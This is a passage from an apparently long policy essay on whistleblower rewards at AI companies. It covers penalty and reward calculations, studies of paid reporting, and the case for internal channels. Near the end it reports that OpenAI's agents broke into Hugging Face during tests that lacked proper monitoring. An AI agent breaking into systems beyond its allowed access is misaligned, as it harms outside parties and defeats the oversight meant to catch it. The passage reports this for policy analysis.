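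8. **Publicise the programme**, for example through mandatory training. The SEC's programme started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it.
9. **Show that the office is effective.** Endorsements from officials and industry leaders would help, because potential whistleblowers often doubt that anyone will act.
10. **Give advice before people report.** Whistleblowers are often under severe stress, and it may be hard to tell whether an unreleased model breaks a rule.

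They also suggest that informants abroad, such as those in Taiwan's chip industry, could receive S visas, which the United States grants to foreigners who help law enforcement.

Much of this would be useful even if the office never paid anyone. An engineer who could ask an official adviser whether a missing test breaks the law could judge much better whether to report it. AIWI offers a private version, Third Opinion, though private experts can't open an investigation. Ganz and Koch describe it as a way for insiders to consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

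Unlike the other recommendations, the one on penalties is not something the office could carry out, because only a legislature can decide what AI companies must do and how much they pay if they don't. The cases provide little direct evidence about rewards, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely more on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's record.

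### Rewards for exposing chip smugglers

The closest Congress has come to a reward scheme for AI is a bill about hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. IAPS reports that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This was discovered only after an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work. Someone inside one of the front companies could have revealed it much earlier.

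The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a US Senate bill introduced by Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, would give such people a reason to come forward. Under the original text, the Commerce Department would open a secure website for reports and accept anonymous ones. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, in most cases, another 180 to finish investigating. Whistleblowers would get an update every 30 days. If their information led to a fine, they could receive 10–30% of the amount collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Foreign citizens could claim too, which matters because most violations happen abroad.

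IAPS uses the Huawei case to show how large a reward could be. The department can fine an offender up to twice the value of the illegal transaction, and TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion, so a whistleblower could have earned up to $300 million. Small resellers in places like Singapore or Malaysia are harder to fine, so their employees might earn nothing for equally good information.

The original text has two weaknesses that an AI office should not copy. It says that the department "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must pay one to anybody who qualifies, so an official could accept the information and refuse to pay. It also bars most compliance and internal audit staff from collecting an award unless an exception applies, such as having told the company at least 120 days earlier. This restriction is meant to stop people from profiting from problems they are paid to fix, and Beri and Baker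 would also consider treating auditors less generously. But the nearest equivalents at an AI developer are the safety researchers, who are the most likely to know that a model is dangerous. It would be better to let them claim an award once the company has had a reasonable time to respond.

The bill has met hardly any opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). On the same day, the committee unanimously approved a separate bill to raise civil penalties for export violations, which would make the rewards larger. The Senate amended the Rounds-Warner bill and passed it without objection on 20 May, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. The tracking site wtfvote.us then listed it as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning that it was waiting there and had not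 gone to a committee.

House leaders could still add the programme to the annual defence bill, whose text a senior Republican released on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the bill and does not mention rewards for whistleblowers, but the bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and a short news story may have left the programme out. If Congress does not pass the programme, either in this bill or separately, before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

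The Senate's vote suggests that paying for tips about chip smuggling to China is not very controversial. A scheme aimed at the conduct of American AI companies would probably meet more resistance. Beri and Baker expect that too, and warn that introducing very high penalties and rewards all at once could make companies fight other kinds of oversight, such as audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and adding more later.

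### How large a reward should be

The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati has built an economic model of how large a whistleblower's reward should be. As Beri and Baker summarise it, the reward should rise with what the wrongdoer expects to gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it.

The whistleblower's loss matters because someone with more to lose needs more persuading. The wrongdoer's gain matters because a company that gains more from breaking a rule is harder to deter. Suppose a company would gain $40 million by breaking a rule and would pay $100 million if caught. If it thinks only about money, it will obey when the chance of getting caught is above 40%. If the gain is $80 million, the chance has to be above 80%. A larger reward persuades more employees to report, which raises the chance of getting caught.

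The reward also has to stay below the penalty, because otherwise the whistleblower and the company could collude. With a penalty of $1 million and a reward of $1.5 million, for example, a manager could break the law, have a friend report it, pay the penalty and split the remaining $500,000 with the friend.

False reports waste investigators' time, but Beri and Baker argue that their effect on deterrence depends on how often they succeed. If an innocent company is nearly as likely to pay a penalty as a guilty one, it gains little by obeying the law. An office that sorts tips carefully can therefore offer large rewards without weakening companies' incentive to obey the law, even if many of the tips are worthless.

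Beri and Baker think both of Givati's factors are unusually large in AI. A developer that gains a lead over its rivals by breaking a rule could profit enormously. An employee who reports it could lose very high pay, as well as friends and future job offers in a close-knit industry. As an extreme example of this pay, Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

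### What an engineer would need

SB 53 helps show whether penalties in AI are large enough to support rewards. It allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. California does not share this money with whistleblowers, but if it paid them 10–30%, as the SEC does, the engineer with the missing test would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a $1 million penalty.

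Suppose the engineer earns the Anthropic median of about $557,000 a year, including shares. In Beri and Baker's cases, between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, so 60% is a reasonable starting assumption. If retaliation costs the engineer one year's pay, the expected loss is 60% of $557,000, or about $334,000, which is more than the maximum reward of $300,000.

The same reasoning shows how large the penalty would have to be. The reward covers the expected loss when

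penalty ≥ (chance of retaliation × loss) ÷ (chance that the report succeeds × share paid).

The table below gives the smallest sufficient penalty for three losses, with the chance of retaliation held at 60%. It covers a report that is certain to succeed and one with a 25% chance of success.

| Loss if the company retaliates | Certain success, 30% share | Certain success, 10% share | 25% chance, 30% share | 25% chance, 10% share |
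|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's pay ($557,000) | $1.1 million | $3.3 million | $4.5 million | $13.4 million |
| Three years' pay ($1.67 million) | $3.3 million | $10.0 million | $13.4 million | $40.1 million |
| One year's pay and a further $2 million in shares | $5.1 million | $15.3 million | $20.5 million | $61.4 million |

Every figure is above SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation. With a 25% chance of success, even a reward equal to the whole penalty would be worth $250,000 on average, less than the expected loss of one year's pay. California could not solve this by raising the reward further, because Givati's limit rules out a reward above the penalty.

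A 25% chance may be too high, since the SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid 47 people. But an insider with documents must have better odds than the average tipster.

The estimated loss, on the other hand, may be too high. Beri and Baker count harassment as retaliation, and only 20–30% of their whistleblowers were unfairly dismissed. If the engineer has a 25% chance of losing a year's pay and no other risk, the expected loss falls to about $139,000. A 30% share of a $1 million penalty would cover that if the report were certain to succeed, but not if it had only a 25% chance of success. A worker who can recover lost pay in court, or who already feels a duty to report, also needs a smaller reward. The calculation leaves out legal costs and the years a whistleblower may wait for the money, both of which raise the reward needed.

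A penalty of $1 million is also a weak deterrent. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in that much in under two hours, and launching a model a few weeks early could easily be worth more. Gitau and colleagues propose a 1% fine for retaliation. If a legislature extended that fine to safety violations, the same company could owe $50 million, enough to cover every figure in the table except the last one in the bottom row.

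### No violation, no reward

Larger fines would not help someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken. In LawAI's example of a model that helps terrorists use conventional explosives, the developer may have broken no rule. If so, there would be no fine, and a safety researcher entitled to 30% of it would receive no money for reporting the danger.

Even where there is a rule, a scheme that gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty can pay much more for a late report than for an early one, although the early one is far more useful. Suppose the engineer reports the missing test before the launch, the authority calls the company, and the company runs the test. There may then be no violation to punish and no penalty to share. If the engineer waits until after the launch, the company has broken its published framework and the state can impose a penalty. This matters less in finance,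 where investigators can often recover money after a fraud, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model whose weights are available to download.

The size of the penalty may also depend little on the danger. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million whether the skipped test concerned a minor risk or a biological weapon.

One response is to write more rules, so that more dangers become violations. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI somewhat as the United States regulates aircraft, would require developers to get official approval before training a very large model and again before deploying it. It also recommends stronger whistleblower protection. A company that secretly used an unapproved model internally would be breaking the law, and an employee who revealed this could earn a share of the fine. But legislators would first have to agree on when a model is safe enough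 to approve.

Shared penalties fit international agreements even less well, because a government that had secretly broken a treaty would be unlikely to pay a fine for the whistleblower to share. The reward would have to come from somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an AI treaty. It describes them as relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

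### Ways to pay without a fine

Some published proposals would give whistleblowers money even when the company has broken no AI rule. They rely on the law against retaliation, which a company can break by punishing someone for a lawful warning. One proposal is to compensate whistleblowers for lost shares. Ganz and Koch support this and would also give the fines for retaliation to the worker who suffered it, as California does.

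Fixed awards and a public compensation fund would go further. Neither Beri and Baker nor Ganz and Koch propose them. The table includes them as inferences from how other schemes work.

| Way of paying | When the whistleblower gets money | Must the company have broken an AI rule? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the penalty | The authority collects a penalty | Yes | Proposed by Beri and Baker |
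| Compensation for lost shares | The worker wins a retaliation case | No | Proposed by Ganz and Koch |
| Retaliation fines paid to the worker | A court or agency fines the company for retaliating | No | Proposed by Ganz and Koch |
| Fixed award | The office confirms a serious danger | No | Inference |
| Public compensation fund | The worker shows a loss caused by a credible report | No | Inference |

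The most direct solution would be a fixed award, perhaps $500,000, for anyone who revealed a substantial and specific danger that the office had not known about. The engineer could then report the missing test before the launch and still qualify for the award. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme is a precedent. It has paid for information about terrorism since the 1980s without relying on fines to fund its awards.

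But fixed awards remove a protection against fraud. IAPS argues that people are unlikely to stage export violations to report them, because the reward comes only from money the offender has paid. With a fixed award, two colleagues could weaken a model's safeguards, report the result and share $500,000 of public money. The office would also have to decide which dangers were serious, on questions where experts disagree widely, and every rejected claimant would have a reason to appeal. Small awards after a technical review might be manageable, but an award big enough to replace several years of an engineer's pay would give people a strong incentive to fake a danger.

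A compensation fund avoids most of this because nobody can profit from it. Workers would have to show that they had lost pay or shares because they made a credible report to an authority, and the fund would replace the loss up to some limit. It could pay during the retaliation case and reclaim the money from the employer afterwards. This would matter most to people who can't afford to wait for a court. Someone who expected to be dismissed anyway could still file a weak report to qualify, so the office would need to check both the report and the reason for the dismissal. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers, but a private charity can't compel an employer to repay it.

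The fund would need a reliable source of money. IAPS estimates that the chip-smuggling programme might need one or two years to collect enough from penalties, and the Commerce Department's export penalties had a median of $29 million a year from 2011. AI penalties of at most $1 million each would bring in much less. IAPS also warns that an agency has a reason to pursue unjust fines if it can spend the money on its general enforcement work. Congress could avoid both problems by financing the fund from the ordinary budget or a charge on large developers. Replacing a year's pay for 20 engineers at Anthropic's median would cost about $11 million.

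## The case against paying, and what studies of rewards show

Many opponents of rewards want more whistleblowing, but they think money would bring in worse reports and weaken the reasons people already have for speaking up. Britain's financial regulators set out this view most fully in 2014, after a parliamentary commission recommended that they study the American schemes. Much of the research that tests their objections has appeared since.

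### Why British regulators refused to pay

In autumn 2013 Britain's two bank supervisors, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, sent officials to the SEC and other American agencies, and one of them lent the SEC a member of staff. The two regulators concluded in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament, that rewards were unlikely to increase the number or quality of reports.

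Some of their complaints were practical. The American agencies paid rewards only out of fines, so no more than a handful of people had qualified since 2010. The schemes were complex to administer and generated large legal fees. Confidentiality also made it harder to protect employees, because an agency could not warn a company against retaliating against a particular employee without revealing who had reported it.

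The regulators also wrote that none of the agencies had seen a significant rise in reports, and that no empirical evidence showed that rewards worked. The SEC's programme was only about three years old at the time, so the first claim settled little. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) calls the second incorrect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) had already found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in an industry where they could often claim a reward. Tips to the SEC later grew too, but that is weak evidence that rewards work, because whistleblowing cases at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority rose by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without any rewards.

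Fewer than 1% of the regulators' own whistleblowing cases led to a fine. Most led to closer supervision, in which the regulator gets the firm to fix the problem. An AI authority that worked this way would do a lot of good but have almost no penalties to share with whistleblowers.

The National Whistleblower Center (2018), an American campaign group, complained to the Bank of England that the note contained "significant inconsistencies and misleading information" and that people were still using it to guide policy. *The Inside Track* (2024), a study funded by the UK Foreign Office, reports that many countries now have reward programmes for reporting financial crime. In November 2025 Britain's tax authority launched a scheme that pays informants 15–30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

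### Do rewards attract false reports?

The regulators feared that rewards would attract opportunists with rumours or outdated information, and that innocent companies would suffer. Someone might lure colleagues into an illegal trade in order to report them. If a case reached court, the defence could point out that the main witness stood to profit from a conviction.

Dyck and colleagues indirectly tested whether rewards encourage weak claims. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to work out who first exposed it. Healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, so employees who expose fraud there can often bring a qui tam lawsuit, while employees in most other industries cannot. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. If rewards also encouraged baseless accusations, healthcare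 companies should have faced a higher proportion of frivolous lawsuits, but they faced a lower one. The study counted a lawsuit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or the company settled for less than $3 million.

This comparison is less solid than it looks. Employees exposed only 27 of the frauds, and the percentages imply that fewer than ten of those were in healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavier regulation nor flatter management could explain the gap, but healthcare workers may differ from other employees in ways that nobody measured. Shareholders brought the frivolous lawsuits, so those cases provide little evidence about the quality of employees' own reports.

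In the same study, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected who exposed fraud, which weakens the case for relying only on a ban on retaliation. However, their data ended two years after Congress passed the law, and the Labor Department was interpreting it narrowly at the time.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to an experiment. They obtained records of 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period, rulings by three federal appeals courts each raised the likely payout, but only in that court's region. The 2002 ruling, for example, let whistleblowers recover more than they had alleged in their first complaint. Dey and colleagues could therefore compare lawsuits in the affected regions with lawsuits elsewhere, before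 and after each ruling.

Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined a larger share of cases, and a larger share settled. If money had attracted mainly weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

Settlements are an imperfect sign of merit, because a company that faces a larger penalty has more reason to settle even a weak claim. The 1994 ruling also reduced the Justice Department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined, which gave it a reason to join more cases regardless of their merit. Still, three measures moved in the same direction, opposite to what the critics had predicted.

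Both studies are about lawsuits, whereas the proposed AI office would receive tips. A lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds will usually turn away a hopeless client, and the False Claims Act bars claims that merely repeat an earlier lawsuit or public information. Sending a tip takes almost no effort. *Noise Reduction*, by Casey and Niblett, uses an economic model to examine how lawsuits might screen out poor information better than an agency does. Even with lawyers screening cases, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied ended in a settlement. An AI office should expect a much lower success rate for its tips, similar to what the SEC has seen.

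More reports are of limited use unless companies behave better. Heemin Lee found that companies subject to state reward laws were 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. In later work, Berger and Lee found that the laws had a stronger deterrent effect where whistleblowers stood to gain more, but did not measure what the laws cost honest companies.

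### Does money displace conscience?

A person who would report wrongdoing because it is right may hesitate once a reward makes reporting look like a way to get rich. Psychologists call this motivational crowding. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, in certain contexts, offering a reward produced less reporting than offering nothing. If this effect is common, a government could spend a lot on rewards and receive fewer reports.

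Butler and colleagues looked for the effect among 471 students in California. They put some of the students into firms of one manager and two employees, who first solved problems together to build loyalty. The manager could then break the rules, which would double a fund the firm shared but cost each of six outsiders a dollar. The employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, and in about half of the sessions it also earned a $5 reward.

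Sessions of the experiment also differed in whether the outsiders knew that the manager's conduct would hurt them and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees who were willing to report.

| Setting | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Outsiders unaware of the harm, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
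| Outsiders aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Outsiders aware of the harm, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings. It made no difference in the fourth, where the outsiders knew about the harm but could not comment. Butler and colleagues suggest that visible harm may already have given employees a moral reason to report, which the money then displaced. They did not design the experiment to test this, and only 46 employees took part in that setting.

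*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2022) found a clearer case of rewards backfiring, this time outside the laboratory. Researchers telephoned 2,040 staff at 151 Afghan schools and asked whether any colleagues had missed work. They offered some staff a small payment for each colleague they reported absent. They also told some that the education ministry might see the reports and punish absentees, and promised others that it would not.

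When punishment was possible, the payment reduced the share of staff who reported anyone from 15% to 10%. When the researchers ruled punishment out, the payment raised that share from 6% to 12%. Staff were therefore willing to take money for information, but less willing if it would get a colleague into trouble. In a later survey, 42% said unpaid reporting was wrong, while 69% had reservations about paid reporting. Rewards backfired only in schools where most staff opposed them.

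Fiorin's study also found that payment did not make reports less accurate. Staff who were away when inspectors visited were three times as likely to be reported as those who were there.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the results. The students had met their managers an hour earlier and could cost them a few dollars. The Afghan staff were naming people they worked with every day, often in small communities, for a payment worth a few hours' work. Fiorin accepts that a larger reward might have overcome their reluctance. Beri and Baker also call the experimental evidence on whether rewards displace other motives conflicting, but they support paying AI whistleblowers because they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

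Researchers can also look for displaced motives by interviewing whistleblowers who could have been paid. For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 whistleblowers from 17 qui tam cases. Bankhead (2010) reported that the government had recovered more than $6 billion from the companies. The interviewees' three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of the money. Half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows* (2010) reports that 82% of those who had worked for the companies faced pressure from their employer, including dismissal and intimidation.

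These interviews make it hard to believe that a reward simply replaces conscience, but they don't show that the same people would have sued without a reward. Few people tell a researcher that they sued for the money, and someone with strong principles may still need the prospect of a reward before risking a career.

The British regulators had a different moral objection. They thought it odd to pay well-off professionals for reporting wrongdoing, which was arguably already their duty. A laboratory experiment in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) gives this view some support. Rewards made people more likely to report misconduct, but so did fines for staying silent and a simple command to report. A legislature that wanted more reports from AI companies could therefore start by requiring certain employees to report serious dangers. That would cost almost nothing and would avoid the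 suspicion that employees spoke up for money. But it would expose frightened employees to punishment for keeping quiet, so it would be unfair without strong protection against retaliation.

### Waiting for the penalty to grow

Some whistleblowers may let a violation continue because their award is a share of the fine, which can grow if they wait. The main safeguard is competition, since under the False Claims Act a whistleblower who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague who files first. The SEC can also reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably.

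Competition to report first discourages delay only if enough people know about the problem. Suppose an employee could collect $200,000 by reporting today, or $400,000 by reporting in six months if nobody else reports first. An employee who cared only about money would wait if the chance of nobody else reporting was above 50%. If one colleague also knows and has a 20% chance of reporting in that time, that chance is 80%, so the employee would wait. With five such colleagues acting independently, it falls to 33%, and the employee would report now. AI developers may restrict their most sensitive test results to a few people, which would leave little competition where early reports matter most.

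There is little direct evidence that whistleblowers deliberately delay their reports. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But hardly any of them could expect a reward, so this mainly shows how fast people report when they have no financial reason to wait. A reward scheme for AI whistleblowers could address much of the problem by reducing the award for each month of unexplained delay.

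### Going over the company's head

The British regulators were asking banks to build better internal channels at the time. They thought that offering large rewards for reports to the regulator would undermine this work, because staff would stop raising concerns inside the firm and companies would have less reason to take their own channels seriously. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, a 2025 article, identifies this fear as a main reason many countries still refuse to pay.

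Dey and colleagues found no trade-off between rewards and internal reporting in their data. After the rulings that raised payouts, the share of whistleblowers who had told their company before suing did not fall. Professor Iwasaki also disputes the trade-off, according to *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News.

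The finding is weaker than it sounds. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, an earlier paper by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), found that half of whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the authorities. If 50 of 100 lawsuits followed an internal report, and higher payouts added seven lawsuits from whistleblowers who all bypassed the company, the share would drop only from 50% to about 47%, which is easy to miss. Lawsuit data also leave out employees who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and had no reason to sue.

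Employees who bypass the company often seem to have good reason. Heese and colleagues found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, and that those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues examined, employees said that the company opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10%, and ignored them in most of the others. These accusations come from people who ended up in court, so they probably make the average company look worse than it is.

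### Trust between colleagues

People who work together need to admit mistakes and discuss problems freely. Critics worry that they will stop doing so if any of them could profit from reporting the others.

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment on trust that tested legal protection rather than rewards. A student playing a manager could embezzle money from a third party, and another playing an employee saw this and could report it. The manager then decided how much money to entrust to the employee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the employee chose how much to give back, so both could gain if the manager trusted the employee.

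In some rounds an employee who reported was immune from financial punishment, and in some the manager did not learn of the report until afterwards. These protections led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports, since an employee could gain immunity by reporting a manager who had done nothing wrong. When employees had both immunity and anonymity, managers entrusted significantly less money to them.

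Wallmeier attributes the loss of trust to a loss of information. An employee who sees embezzlement and keeps quiet shows loyalty to the manager, and once protection has deterred most embezzlement, employees have fewer chances to show it. A public authority need not regret losing trust that depends on covering up a crime. The false reports are a more serious problem, but they arise even without rewards, so people who object to rewards because of them should have the same worry about a ban on retaliation.

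Very large rewards may also damage trust by making managers secretive. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Lin Nan. A manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and must decide whether to tell a worker who could either fix it or report it to the authorities. The manager tells the worker when the reward is moderate but keeps quiet when it is too large, which leaves the worker unable to fix or report the defect.

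Safety researchers at AI companies would be especially vulnerable to this, because they can't investigate problems nobody tells them about. The model suggests that the larger rewards Beri and Baker want for AI could backfire, though theory alone can't show how large a reward would make managers start hiding information.

### What 30 famous cases can and cannot show

Beri and Baker's data set is the only one of these built with AI policy in mind. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent one and a half to three hours researching each case, mainly from interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

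| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Some financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Many of the whistleblowers had more than one motive. Beri and Baker found only one person who may have acted for money alone, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

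The sample can't show that conscience makes people report or that money hardly matters, because everyone in it reported wrongdoing successfully. A researcher would have to compare them with people who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. Suppose that 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing and that 900 of them are morally troubled by it. If 26 of the 900 report it, along with four of the other 100, then 87% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive. But only 2.9% of the troubled employees reported, compared with 4% of the untroubled ones. Moral concern is common among the whistleblowers in this example only because it is common among all the employees.

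The low figure for financial motives is just as hard to interpret, because so few of the 30 used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker tried to record information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

The sample also favors famous whistleblowers. Named whistleblowers make better news stories than anonymous ones, so the 13% who sought anonymity probably understates how many ordinary whistleblowers want it. Larger samples do not suggest that this bias also inflated the retaliation figure. According to the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, employees escaped retaliation in only 21% of cases, and companies fired more than a third of the employees.

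Famous cases mislead most about the size of rewards. Three whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect about $140,000, based on a sample that includes the many people who sued and won nothing.

### Private money for confidential information

Official rewards go to people who report to an authority. After the Right to Warn letter, some people who sympathised with its signatories asked whether private donors should pay AI employees to break their confidentiality agreements. An employee who breaks one is more likely to face a lawsuit and a damaged career than prison, and a donor could cover the cost.

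Donors can't tell what the information is worth until they have heard it. They might pay for fascinating gossip that changes nothing, when the money could have done more good elsewhere. The offer might also delay disclosures, because an employee who would have spoken for nothing could wait to be paid. Sceptics add that a person who knows something alarming should disclose it despite the sacrifice and seek help with the costs afterwards.

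Supporters of the idea answer that few people will risk so much on the hope of help later. They suggest that the employee could first outline the information to trusted experts, such as the scientists who endorsed the letter. The experts could then advise donors whether full disclosure was worth paying for. A contract with the donor might stop the employee from bargaining for more.

This would make it easier to value the information, but the first conversation might break the agreement. The company could also sue the donor, because American law often allows a claim against someone who induces another person to break a contract. And once employees at AI companies got used to selling secrets to well-meaning donors, competitors and foreign governments could make them better offers.

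It would be safer for donors to promise in advance to cover the legal costs and lost pay of anyone who suffers for making a lawful report. Employees would have little reason to hold out for more, because the payment would depend on their losses and not on how valuable the secret seemed. AIWI's defence grants already work roughly like this. But they don't help someone whose information no authority will act on, and people who want to buy disclosures care most about that case.

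### Which findings apply to AI

An engineer who finds that a developer skipped a promised safety test is in much the same position as a billing clerk who finds false invoices, because an investigator can check whether the test results exist. If the law fines developers for breaking such promises, the studies of fraud give good reason to expect that a reward would produce more reports and that many of them would be sound.

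The studies are a poor guide to reports that a model is dangerous. Researchers can tell roughly which fraud claims had merit because companies eventually pay or courts throw the claims out. If a safety researcher warns that a model could help terrorists and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, the company may have fixed the flaw in time, or everyone may have been lucky. An office that paid for such warnings would find it hard to measure how many were false, or to tell whether a larger reward was bringing in better information or only more reports.

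*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* argues that rewards make sense for environmental crimes partly because environmental damage is hard to undo. The same reasoning applies to releasing a dangerous model, but the fraud studies mostly concern reports made after the harm had begun.

The sums don't apply to AI companies either. Dey and colleagues estimate, based on the neighbourhoods where people lived, that whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6%, or about $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues. An expected reward of $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 20 years. An Anthropic engineer on the median pay of about $557,000 who lost the same percentage would lose about $48,000 a year, which the same reward would cover for only about three years.

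The experiments are more useful for deciding how to design a scheme. Fiorin's results suggest that AI staff may refuse money for a report that would harm a colleague they know. The company pays any fine under SB 53, which should make a reward easier to accept. Staff might still refuse if they expected the company to blame a colleague who had skipped a test.

Anonymity raises a harder problem, because in the experiment by Butler and colleagues the reward failed when the public knew about the harm but could not praise or blame the whistleblower. A reward could fail in a similar way if an authority announced a fine over a dangerous model but kept the whistleblower's name secret. The choices of 46 students are too little evidence to justify giving up anonymity, which AI staff need for their own protection. But before a legislature fixed the terms, it would cost little to survey AI employees on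 whether they would report a given danger with and without a reward, and with and without their names attached.

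## The case for company channels and confidentiality

Rewards and bans on retaliation both make it easier for employees to report concerns to the government. Many executives would rather hear those concerns first and keep them confidential, and they have better reasons than avoiding embarrassment. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 tested those reasons.

### Why a company would want to hear first

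Some details are dangerous no matter who reveals them or why. An attacker could learn what to avoid from an explanation of how a developer monitors its models, or use a description of its computer systems to help steal a model. Employees may not recognise which details matter, because a fact that looks harmless can be useful to someone who already knows the rest. Companies also have reason to worry about spies. In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

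The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who are allowed to decide for themselves what to share. Suppose 200 employees know something that should stay secret, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to pass on. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 87%. Requiring everyone to ask first removes much of that risk.

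Trade secret law also gives companies a reason to enforce confidentiality. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that overlooks informal sharing by well-meaning researchers may find it harder to sue an employee who takes the same information to a competitor.

Safety work also depends on people writing down things that look bad. A researcher who suspects that a test is flawed should tell colleagues while still unsure. If people expect their notes to reach a rival or a newspaper, they will hesitate to write down such doubts, and managers will let fewer people read the notes. OpenAI made a similar argument when it defended the dismissals, writing that its work required "a high degree of trust".

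The people nearest a problem can usually fix it fastest. If an engineer who finds that a test for bioweapon risks is missing tells the right manager, the team can run it that week. An agency would first have to learn what the test measures, ask for the records and wait for the company's lawyers to reply. Even some campaigners for whistleblowers accept much of this argument. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that good internal reporting systems reduce misconduct and can stop small problems from becoming crises.

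The case for secrecy is stronger for some reports than for others. As few people as possible should see a report on how to get around a model's safeguards, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from a report that nobody ran a test. A regulator can receive both kinds of report in confidence, so the danger of leaks is a good reason to limit who receives a report, but not to make the company the only recipient.

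The argument about speed assumes that managers want to fix the problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 members of Congress cited New York Times reporting on the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the reporting, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

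On the day of that letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The test had the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that heeding the two employees' warning might have made a difference. They had noticed the problem early and told people with the power to fix it, which is how an internal channel should work. The channel failed because fixing the problem would have slowed the launch.

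### What the companies offer

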